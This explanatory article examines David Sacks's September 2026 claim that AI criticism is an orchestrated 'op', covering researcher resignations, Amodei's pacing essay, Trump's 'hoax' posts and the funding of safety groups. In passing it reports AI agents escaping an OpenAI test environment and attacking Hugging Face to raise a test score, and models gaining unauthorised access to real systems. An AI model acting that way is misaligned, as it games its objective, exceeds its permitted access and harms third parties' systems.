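# David Sacks's claim that criticism of AI is a well-orchestrated "op"

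## Who is David Sacks, and what set off the dispute of September 2026?

David Sacks is an American technology investor who advises President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 he said on Fox that criticism of AI was a well-orchestrated "op", slang for a "psychological operation", meaning a secretly organised effort to steer public opinion while appearing spontaneous. Trump called fears about AI a hoax around the same time. Both men were responding to warnings from inside the AI industry. On 8 September a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed.

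The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, which a few companies make. Two labels recur in it: "doomer", a dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, and "accelerationist", someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Neither label fits the two chief executives well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei complains that people accuse his company of "doomerism", but he also predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described Altman as a leading proponent of AI acceleration about six weeks before he endorsed Amodei's call.

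### Sacks and his posts

Sacks, who hosts the podcast *All-In*, was an early executive at the payments company PayPal, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted when he entered the government. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and was still a partner there in March 2026, according to Bose's Reuters report on his departure from the White House. His critics, including the campaign group Revolving Door Project in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), complain mainly about his investments in AI and cryptocurrency.

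In December 2024, President-elect Trump picked Sacks for two jobs. McKenzie (2024), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, wrote that Sacks would lead a council of science advisers and fill a new role as "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. "Czar" is Washington shorthand for an official who runs one subject for the president, and the formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Sacks held that job as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work in any twelve months. Because the limit counts only days worked, he could stay in the job well past a year. Bose writes that during this time he presided over a loosening of Biden-era restrictions on shipments of AI chips to China. On 26 March 2026, he told Bloomberg Television that his time was up and that he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework.

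That history explains why the September coverage describes him in different ways. CBS News called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Reuters called him an "outside tech adviser" in a report by Rozen (2026), *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. Both descriptions are fair, because he no longer ran anything in the White House but still spoke as someone close to the president's policy.

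The post he kept is on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, which Trump re-established by an executive order of 23 January 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The council advises the president on science, technology, education and innovation policy. Its co-chairs may ask federal agencies for information and request security clearances for members so that the council can advise on classified matters. Members are unpaid. The order does not let the council write rules, license AI models or overrule an agency, and it leaves every department's legal authority unchanged. The president could ignore any PCAST recommendation, whether it was to regulate frontier AI or to leave the industry alone.

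Sacks is the council's co-chair, though some accounts call him its chair. Trump's order provides for two co-chairs, and the White House named Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The use of "chair" probably dates from December 2024, when the news was that Trump had chosen Sacks to "lead" PCAST. Even careful outlets still use it, and Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, has "co-chairs" in the article but "chair" in a photo caption. The order ties Sacks's seat to the office of Special Advisor. The day after the White House confirmed him in the seat, he announced that he was leaving that office, but Reuters was still calling him co-chair in September.

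Taylor found that almost all of the first thirteen members of the council Sacks helps to lead were current or former chief executives of technology companies. They included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Only one member, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist, whereas university scientists held eight of fifteen seats in Trump's first term. The March list included nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the September warnings.

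### From the July attack to the resignations

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to; they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Associated Press, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents were less severe. Altman said he had felt the Hugging Face breach "viscerally", and Axios reported that it led OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

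By the end of July, employees of the leading companies were also signing "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, counted more than 1,100 signatories from the frontier companies, including Amodei. It also reported that critics quickly accused the signatories of naivety about China, virtue signalling and seeking regulatory capture, which means regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs, for example by keeping out smaller rivals. Critics therefore suspected the companies' motives well before Sacks spoke on Fox.

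Talk of a slowdown was also already under way. On 6 September Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, a post on his blog, remarked on how much agreement had formed in the industry, "even at its heights". He quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thought that no company had solved monitoring and alignment (making an AI system's aims match what its makers intend) well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and who hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, treats the resignation of 8 September as the spark for the new interest in reform. The resignation certainly brought the subject to a mass audience, but people in senior positions had been making the argument for weeks.

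The man who resigned was Jacob Coxon, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In seven posts on the social platform X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning an AI system much smarter than any human that would help to build its own successors. He also wrote that people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end ...".

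That last sentence is testimony only about what Coxon's colleagues think, so it could be accurate even if they are wrong about the danger. Two current Anthropic employees quickly replied in agreement, according to the Associated Press. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent. It is harder to know how many of the staff share such an estimate, since those who disagree have less reason to post about it. The Associated Press attributed the fear only to "some" of the people working on AI.

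Coxon blamed competition, telling Mills (2026), "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that he had surrendered his shares. Anthropic was then preparing to sell stock to the public, so they may have been worth a lot. Giving them up is evidence against the simplest financial motive, but it does not show whether anyone helped him with the announcement. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", while Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated".

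The Associated Press put the posts' reach at more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), put the total at 169 million views, 28 times the total for the safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier, much-discussed resignation from OpenAI. These numbers are large even though one person can account for several views.

A second Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, is often placed after Coxon in the story. He left before Coxon did, but published his reasons afterwards, on 11 September. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) dates his departure to two weeks earlier, in late August. He says that he had meant to write about it at some point, and that Coxon's resignation made him want to do so now.

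Benton shares Coxon's fear that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any person. He too blames competition, which in his view pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He particularly objects to secrecy, writing that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He asks for more disclosure, stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and independent checks on whether companies keep to adequate safety standards. He does not ask for a halt, and writes that even holding progress at its present pace "could be a win". He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI safety. Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was also moving to independent safety research, according to International Business Times in *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

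### Amodei's essay and Altman's reply

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Associated Press, 2026) gives its length as 3,800 words. Amodei was conciliatory toward Coxon, and paddo quotes him as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build the next generation. He feared that this feedback, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He conceded that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but the agents' conduct alarmed him. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly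 might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That forecast holds only if capabilities keep rising at about their recent speed and neither the agents' behaviour nor the defences against them improve much in the same months. Amodei has better information about the first condition than almost anyone outside the industry. He says he worries about the second, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. A reader can accept that the July attack was serious and still doubt the timetable.

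Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under the "pacing" he proposes, companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. The plan runs from voluntary commitments through government-backed coordination to international agreement. Paddo, who criticized Amodei from the opposite side to Sacks, complained that he had agreed with the whistleblower and then published a plan to keep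 building.

Altman replied on social media the same weekend. He wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also asked the government to help with international coordination.

Sacks first responded within a day, telling the companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) summarised in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. On Monday 14 September Trump dismissed the calls for new rules, share prices slipped, and Sacks told CBS News that the concern was "becoming a panic".

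### What the critics were criticising

"Criticism of AI" covered at least five different complaints in those weeks, and they need different evidence.

Coxon, Benton and Hubinger were talking about extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet, and it depends on arguments about how those systems would behave and on the judgement of people who work with today's systems.

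Cyberattacks are a more immediate worry. Amodei distinguishes attacks that AI agents start on their own, as they did at Hugging Face in July, from attacks by people using AI as a weapon. Better alignment addresses the first kind but does little to stop a criminal whose model obeys him.

The remaining complaints have more to do with ordinary life. The Associated Press reported that, two months before the midterm elections, many voters opposed the construction of more data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Voters also feared that AI would eliminate jobs and undermine their children's education. Amodei mentions economic disruption too, but the researchers say little about schooling or where data centres are built. Parents can object to chatbots in the classroom without having an opinion about superintelligence. Slowing the development of the most advanced AI, as the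 researchers propose, would do little for these voters, because schools would still have today's chatbots.

Some of the critics disagree with each other outright. The Associated Press noted that sceptics think the companies talk of a threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Such a sceptic agrees with Sacks that Coxon's fears are overblown, but may still want the data centre stopped. Evidence that somebody organised or paid for the warnings about extinction would therefore do very little to explain where the opposition to data centres came from.

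## What exactly did Sacks and Trump say, and what had Sacks said before?

Sacks commented on the warnings at least five times between the week of Coxon's resignation and 16 September, and his accusation varied. Sometimes he said people were overreacting, and at other times he said somebody had arranged the reaction. The "op" remark is an example of the second, stronger accusation, and is the hardest of his remarks to trace.

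### Sacks in September 2026

The earliest remark came on *All-In* in the week of the resignation, as the warnings spread across social media. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts suggested the backlash was a coordinated "psyop". They connected it with election season and with the growing threat from open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and run. Basu attributes the suggestion to the hosts as a group, so it is unclear from his account whether Sacks himself chose the word.

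The two motives suggest different culprits. An election-season operation would help the Democrats. Alarm about open-source models would help companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models and lose customers when free ones are good enough. One campaign could serve both groups, but someone would have to show that they had worked together.

Some public evidence supports the part of the claim about the election. Barack Obama said that same week, at an event with Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, that Democrats should make AI a campaign issue (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). But openly campaigning on an issue is ordinary politics, and a party can use a public worry that it did nothing to create.

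On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Sacks made a different argument in a social media post. He told the AI leaders that they set the pace themselves, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He was challenging them to act on their stated fears, a challenge that would make sense whether or not he believed those fears were real.

On Monday 14 September he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" and suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown. That is a much weaker claim than calling it a "psyop", because people can panic without anyone organising them.

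By Wednesday 16 September he was again blaming particular groups. Speaking by video at a Politico event in Washington, he attributed public concern about AI to advocacy campaigns and media coverage. "We've seen this playbook, this fear-mongering playbook, over and over again," he said, which Rozen took to mean worries about AI's effect on American society, a much broader subject than extinction. He also said new regulation was unnecessary because developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and "liable" if something went wrong.

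On the same day, the Washington Examiner published Hallas's article, which included Sacks's suggestion that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. This is the easiest of the September remarks to test, since it concerns one man and one evening. A message from a publicist, a payment or a draft written by someone else would be strong evidence for it.

That leaves Sacks's appearance on *The Ingraham Angle*, Laura Ingraham's Fox News programme, on the evening of 16 September. He posted a clip of about six and a half minutes the next day. SmokingJoe (2026), a user of the conservative forum Free Republic, reposted it in *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night* with a summary based on the on-screen captions. The captions included "BEWARE OF THE GLOBAL ELITES" and a line about Senator Bernie Sanders asking Trump for an AI treaty with China. The summary describes criticism of international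 rules for AI and of "elite or bureaucratic control", but does not contain the word "op".

A summary made from captions could easily leave out a two-letter word, so the absence of "op" is weak evidence that Sacks said something else. Still, the Fox interview is only a possible source for the quotation, which is second-hand and has no confirmed programme or date. "Fear-mongering playbook" and "orchestrated" are safer to quote as Sacks's own words, because reporters attribute them to him alone. The evidence for the idea behind "op" does not depend on the Fox interview, since "psyop" on *All-In* means the same thing.

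### Trump in September 2026

On Sunday 13 September, at the Irish Open golf tournament at his own resort in Doonbeg, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He also told reporters on the trip that "whoever wins with AI wins". The slogan is often dated to the next day because headlines repeated it then, including the one on *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026).

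His Sunday remarks were fairly mild. He said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," and Superville and Tang took him to accept that some regulation was necessary, although he gave no specifics. He also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". At the time, the heads of American AI companies were raising such possibilities most prominently.

On Monday Trump went much further in a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), published by ABC News. He named himself the "Hoax Buster" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which the country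 already had "in spades". Basu noted that Trump put AI fears in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments.

Reports differed slightly on what Trump had called a hoax. In the post quoted by the Associated Press, it was the forecast that AI will take over and destroy humanity. Rozen, writing for Reuters, said it was the executives' calls for federal regulation. Calling the forecast a hoax could mean only that it is wrong, but calling the push for regulation a hoax accuses the executives of not meaning it. Trump may have intended both. Rozen also noted that Trump often uses "hoax" for claims and reports he disputes, so it is hard to tell from the word which accusation he had in mind.

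Trump alleged a broader conspiracy. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. This covers both Coxon's fear of extinction and the complaints of people who do not want a data centre near their homes. Superville and Tang reported that Americans of both parties were raising alarms about farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, and that Republican and Democratic politicians were distancing themselves from data centres, so a conspiracy behind all this opposition would have to include many of Trump's own voters.

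Trump also asked the executives when the leaders of any industry had ever asked for "Regulation that, if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy?" He meant it as a comment on their business sense, but it conflicts with Sacks's accusation, which he had been making since 2025, that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would help the company against smaller rivals. If Trump was right that the rules would ruin the companies, then asking for them was foolish or public-spirited, and greed is a poor explanation. Both men can be right only if they mean different rules, such as a light licensing system that established firms can afford and a strict one that no firm can.

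In another post, Trump claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had in fact temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. This fits his view that a strong president is the right control on AI. It fits less well with the word "hoax", which suggests there is nothing to control, although a model can be dangerous without threatening humanity.

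Later that Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Huang put him on speaker. Huang was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles at the All-In Summit, the conference of Sacks's podcast. Trump told an audience of thousands of technology executives, investors and founders that the fear of an AI takeover was a hoax and that "the robots will not be taking over". He and Huang agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI.

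Huang knows the technology well and had called its risks overblown before. He also runs a company that sells the chips for the data centres. Stocks had slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out, which could reduce demand for those chips. Huang's commercial interests are as much a reason to examine his reassurance closely as Anthropic's are to examine its warnings.

Two weeks later Trump had lunch with industry leaders, and he and several of them spoke to reporters afterwards. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript dated 29 September, lists Huang, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Amodei among the speakers. Amodei spoke 110 of the roughly 6,200 words. Trump was evidently willing to appear with Amodei even though he had dismissed his warnings as a hoax.

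### How Sacks's accusation developed

By August 2025, Sacks had been attacking "doomers" for more than a year, but his main argument then was that they were wrong. In a 600-word post that month, he argued against a scenario in which one company's model starts improving itself and surpasses humanity and every competing model. He wrote that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies were "leapfrogging each other" with every release, as Fortune (2025) reported. He counted five large American companies in vigorous competition. He also wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people still had to set their goals, supply the context and check the results. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his conclusion that healthy competition was good news "that the Doomers did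 not expect".

This is an argument about the technology, and others can check it. Close competition is good evidence against the idea of a single runaway winner. It is much weaker evidence that AI is safe, because five companies with similar models could all have the same trouble controlling them, and Coxon and Benton think competition makes that trouble worse. Later events have done more to weaken Sacks's point about goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing a goal people had given them, a high score on a test, so the attack is still consistent with the literal wording of Sacks's sentence. But they chose a means nobody had asked for, and a model that does that can cause harm without inventing a goal of its own.

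Sacks made the accusation of bad faith two months later. On 14 October 2025, replying to a post by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was now accusing a single company of giving warnings in order to obtain state rules that would hurt start-ups, whereas in August he had discussed whether such warnings were correct.

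Clark answered him on X. The technology site Gizmodo pointed out that Anthropic had generally not opposed the administration. It had backed Trump's AI Action Plan, and the White House had cited its statement as evidence of support. It had also joined a White House pledge on AI in education, and Amodei had appeared at a summit with Trump. The company's limits on surveillance had reportedly caused some friction with federal law enforcement agencies. Anthropic's cooperation with the administration makes it harder to explain its warnings as simple hostility to Trump, but it doesn't disprove the charge, since a company may support the president's plan and still lobby the states for rules that suit it.

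In November 2025 Sacks widened his accusation from a single company to a network. He called it the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a play on "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance between the armed forces and arms makers. The phrase refers to organisations that warn about AI and their donors, many of whom belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, put the alleged sum at $1 billion. The words "plot" and "brainwash" in the headline are Fortune's mocking paraphrase, not Sacks's own words. Basu adds that the network Sacks alleges includes former Biden administration officials.

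According to Sacks's theory in October, Anthropic was targeting legislators and start-ups. By November, it also held that the "Doomer Industrial Complex" was influencing ordinary people, and that they disliked AI because somebody had paid to turn them against it.

Sacks did not always claim that criticism of AI was orchestrated. In January 2026, he warned that America could "lose the AI race" because of too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). Such pessimism could arise without an organized campaign.

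In September 2026, Sacks repeated his accusations from October and November. He had already blamed one company, a network of donors and former officials, advocacy groups and the media. Now he also suspected an individual, Coxon, of taking part in something staged.

Coxon's resignation is difficult to fit into the October 2025 theory that Anthropic was frightening people for its own benefit. Coxon accused Anthropic itself, just as it was preparing to sell shares. If his resignation was part of the company's strategy, the company wanted that accusation made at that moment. This is possible, and Amodei did use the occasion to call for a slowdown. But Amodei would have had reason to respond quickly to a post that tens of millions of people had seen, whether or not he knew about it beforehand. Someone other than Anthropic might also have helped Coxon, in which case the October theory would not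 explain his resignation.

Sacks had believed for almost a year that organised groups were spreading fear of AI. That counts in his favour, because he did not make up the explanation on the spot to deal with an awkward resignation. It is also a reason for caution, because someone who already has an explanation tends to see new events as further examples of it.

### Five claims inside one accusation

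The word "op" combines several claims that people can believe or reject separately. The table lists five of them, with the clearest statement of each and the kind of evidence that would support it.

| Claim | Who made it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The critics coordinate | Sacks and his co-hosts ("psyop"); Sacks on Coxon ("orchestrated") | Private messages, shared scripts, a common timetable |
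| A few donors pay | Sacks on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Grant records, tax filings, contracts |
| The speakers are insincere | Sacks on Anthropic's "fear-mongering" | Private statements that contradict public ones |
| Public worry is manufactured | Sacks at the Politico event | Worry that follows campaigns more closely than events |
| The warnings are false | Trump ("HOAX"); Sacks in August 2025 | Evidence about what AI systems can and will do |

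Proving one claim may make another more likely, but does not prove the other. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" certainly coordinated, since somebody wrote the text and collected the names, but they did so in public and didn't need a donor. Benton followed Coxon's example, choosing to publish after Coxon and giving Coxon's resignation as the reason. An op also requires concealment, meaning a hidden organiser or people who pretend to act independently.

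Funding is little evidence of whether someone is sincere, because donors usually look for people who already agree with them. A researcher who worried about AI before she received a grant did not start worrying because of it. But funding affects whose opinions reach the public, and people can be slow to change their minds when their salary depends on a conclusion, so there is good reason to check a funded group's work carefully. There is also reason to check the work of people who are not paid, since someone can give up his shares, as Coxon did, and still enjoy the attention.

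Even if the speakers were insincere, the public might have ignored them or already been worried for other reasons. A family whose electricity bill has risen can object to a data centre without having heard of Anthropic. Conversely, sincere people could spend so much on advertising that they create a fear that would not otherwise exist.

Some of Sacks's supporters skip these steps and infer orchestration from the speed of events. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) republishes part of an editorial from the website Issues & Insights, whose editors write that in public relations "there are no accidents". They argue that when a subject suddenly becomes popular, it is "because someone or some organization is behind it", and so the panic over AI "can't be organic".

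The editors then undermine their own case by listing earlier warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2023, the physicist Stephen Hawking twelve years ago and Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* in 1965. The message was old, and September brought it more attention. Publicists can produce a surge of attention, but so can events, and the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had just happened. Showing that a campaign was responsible would require evidence of the campaign itself.

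The last claim is the most important and the one the other four support least. Governments and health charities have paid advertising agencies to frighten people about smoking. Those campaigns were coordinated, expensive and designed to change public opinion, but smoking does cause lung cancer. Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of accepting a claim merely because its source is honest. Even if Trump and Sacks are wrong about the conspiracy and every critic of AI is honest and unpaid, AI may still be quite safe, because honest people often make bad forecasts.

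The source of a statement matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. They have to take Coxon's word that his colleagues fear for humanity, because few outsiders can go into the laboratories and ask them. If Sacks proved that someone had scripted the resignation, the public would have good reason to discount Coxon's report, but no new reason to doubt the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI admits.

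The same reasoning applies to messages from the other side. The newsletter Obsolete reports that marketing agencies working on behalf of Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with the AI industry, offered social media influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. This was a coordinated, paid campaign to change public opinion. A viewer who learned about the payment would be right to trust the video less, but she would still need other evidence to judge whether China's progress is dangerous.

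## Is there evidence that the criticism is coordinated and paid for?

The strongest evidence for Sacks's claim is a report published on 24 September 2026, eight days after his Fox interview. Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that the public relations firm DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisation. Pirate Wires also reported that DEY. represents many of the best-known people in AI safety.

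One of its sources, whom it described as having "direct knowledge", said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, which overlapped with Coxon going public. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants work on superintelligence to stop. If the firm was arranging Soares's interviews before Coxon had posted anything, somebody outside Anthropic knew Coxon's post was coming and planned around it.

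### What the publicity reports show

Pirate Wires did not name its sources. Its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and the publication has little sympathy for AI safety campaigners. That is a reason to want the evidence, though a hostile outlet can have good sources. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), posted on Free Republic the next day, only copies the announcement, so it is not a second source.

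The claim that DEY. booked Coxon's interviews is plausible. Two days after his posts, he spoke to Bret Baier of Fox News, in an interview that Markey (2026), in *One on One*, presented to Fox's radio audience. He also spoke to Axios and TIME. He suddenly had a worldwide audience and no press office, so he needed someone to handle press requests. But a publicist who started work on 9 September would explain the interviews as well as one who started in August.

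The claim about Soares matters more because it is about what the firm knew beforehand, but it depends on a single unnamed person. Soares also gives interviews as part of his job, so a firm that represents him would often have some scheduled. It would help to know when DEY. made the bookings and what it told the producers. A dated email promising a big story from inside Anthropic would be excellent evidence for Sacks's claim, but Pirate Wires did not include one in its announcement.

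Pirate Wires also did not say there who paid DEY., or include a reply from Coxon or the firm. Who the client was matters a great deal to Sacks's claim. Coxon may have hired the firm himself, as authors and chief executives do. DEY. may have helped him for nothing, since his fame was useful to its other clients. Or one of the AI safety groups may have paid. Only this last possibility comes close to an "op", because an organisation with a political aim would have been running the publicity for a man who said he was acting alone.

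Coxon's denial is a separate problem. If DEY. was already working for him when he said that no third party was involved, he misled people. That would hurt him more than it would hurt most campaigners, because his warning depends so heavily on his word. If he took the firm on afterwards, the denial was true when he made it.

Coxon's case can be compared with that of Frances Haugen, who left Facebook and exposed its internal research in 2021. A Democratic publicist, Bill Burton, advised her, and an organisation belonging to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar handled her press relations in Europe. Her critics emphasised these connections, but she had brought thousands of pages of Facebook's own documents, which were genuine regardless of who paid for her publicity. Coxon brought mostly testimony, so his publicity arrangements deserve closer attention than hers did.

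### Coxon's connections

People were alleging coordination long before the DEY. story. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) traces the allegation to Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates the funding of charities and campaigns. Within two days of the resignation, Thayer had called Coxon's posts the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" went back a long time and that Coxon had only set it off. Sacks and his co-hosts on *All-In* used the same word that week.

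Thayer had noticed that the accounts of well-known "doomers" amplified Coxon's posts within minutes, when attention counts most with the platform's algorithm. People who worry about AI follow each other and would naturally share a resignation from Anthropic, so the speed would be suspicious only if these accounts normally ignored such news. Showing that they had advance notice would require comparing how fast the same accounts spread earlier resignations, or finding a message that tipped them off.

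He also pointed to the timing. Most of the dozens of members of Congress who called for action were Democrats, and Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence. Thayer asked whether it was not "fortuitous" that a whistleblower had appeared so close to such a radical bill. But politicians seize on news that suits them, and they would have done so here without advance notice. Politicians also raised the alarm in places where the Democrats had nothing to gain. In London, Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI posed "risks to national security".

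A better argument about timing comes from Coxon's shares. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon told Axios he resigned two months before his stock would have vested, or become his to keep. If he had waited for the shares, he would have left in early November, just after the midterm elections. Leaving earlier fits a wish to influence those elections, but it also fits a belief that the danger was urgent.

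In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is trying to build human-level AI, argues that Coxon was a committed believer in AI catastrophe before he worked on a frontier model. In 2021 Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme of Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Effective altruism's career advisers had for years encouraged young people to join the AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel concludes that Coxon did so and then chose when to act.

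Goertzel got the scholarship figure from the Capital Research Center, where Thayer works, and calls it "online gossip" because the records naming individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Thayer and Goertzel are therefore not independent sources on Coxon's funding. Even if the figure is right, it was a modest award to a young mathematician four years before he resigned. Nobody has produced evidence that he was paid to resign.

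Goertzel corrects a popular version of the story, in which an ordinary programmer suddenly became alarmed. Coxon already had views about AI risk, and friends who shared them, before joining the companies. Listeners were entitled to know that, because such a person may notice signs of danger more readily than signs of safety.

But this history weakens the claim that Coxon is insincere, because if he held these beliefs in 2021, he did not invent them for publicity in 2026. Goertzel, who finds effective altruism "unpleasantly weird", accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Coxon may gain a career from his warnings, since he has told TIME that he hopes to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of dangerous AI. But his critics have not produced any private statement of his that contradicts these warnings.

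Musk's position became harder to reconcile with his remark. By late September he too had endorsed finding ways to "pace" frontier AI, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He may have changed his mind, or he may think that somebody stage-managed the warning and that the danger is real anyway, since the two beliefs are compatible.

### The money behind AI safety groups

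Sacks's claim about donors is better documented than his claim about Coxon. When he spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. She lists the groups that promote strict regulation or a halt, then traces their money to its donors. She found hundreds of groups, and much of their money came from a small circle of rich people in the effective altruism movement.

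Roytburg names four of them: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Weiss-Blatt calculates that such donors have put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She describes Moskovitz's organisation, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), as "by far" the largest donor.

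This is a lot of money from very few people, and Sacks is right that it matters. But the $1 billion covers more than campaigning. "Study or reduce" includes engineers who test models and academics who write mathematics, as well as lobbyists and publicists. Open Philanthropy even paid for alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg gives no dates for the total, but it is not an annual budget. It must go back several years, because it includes Bankman-Fried's giving, which ended when FTX failed.

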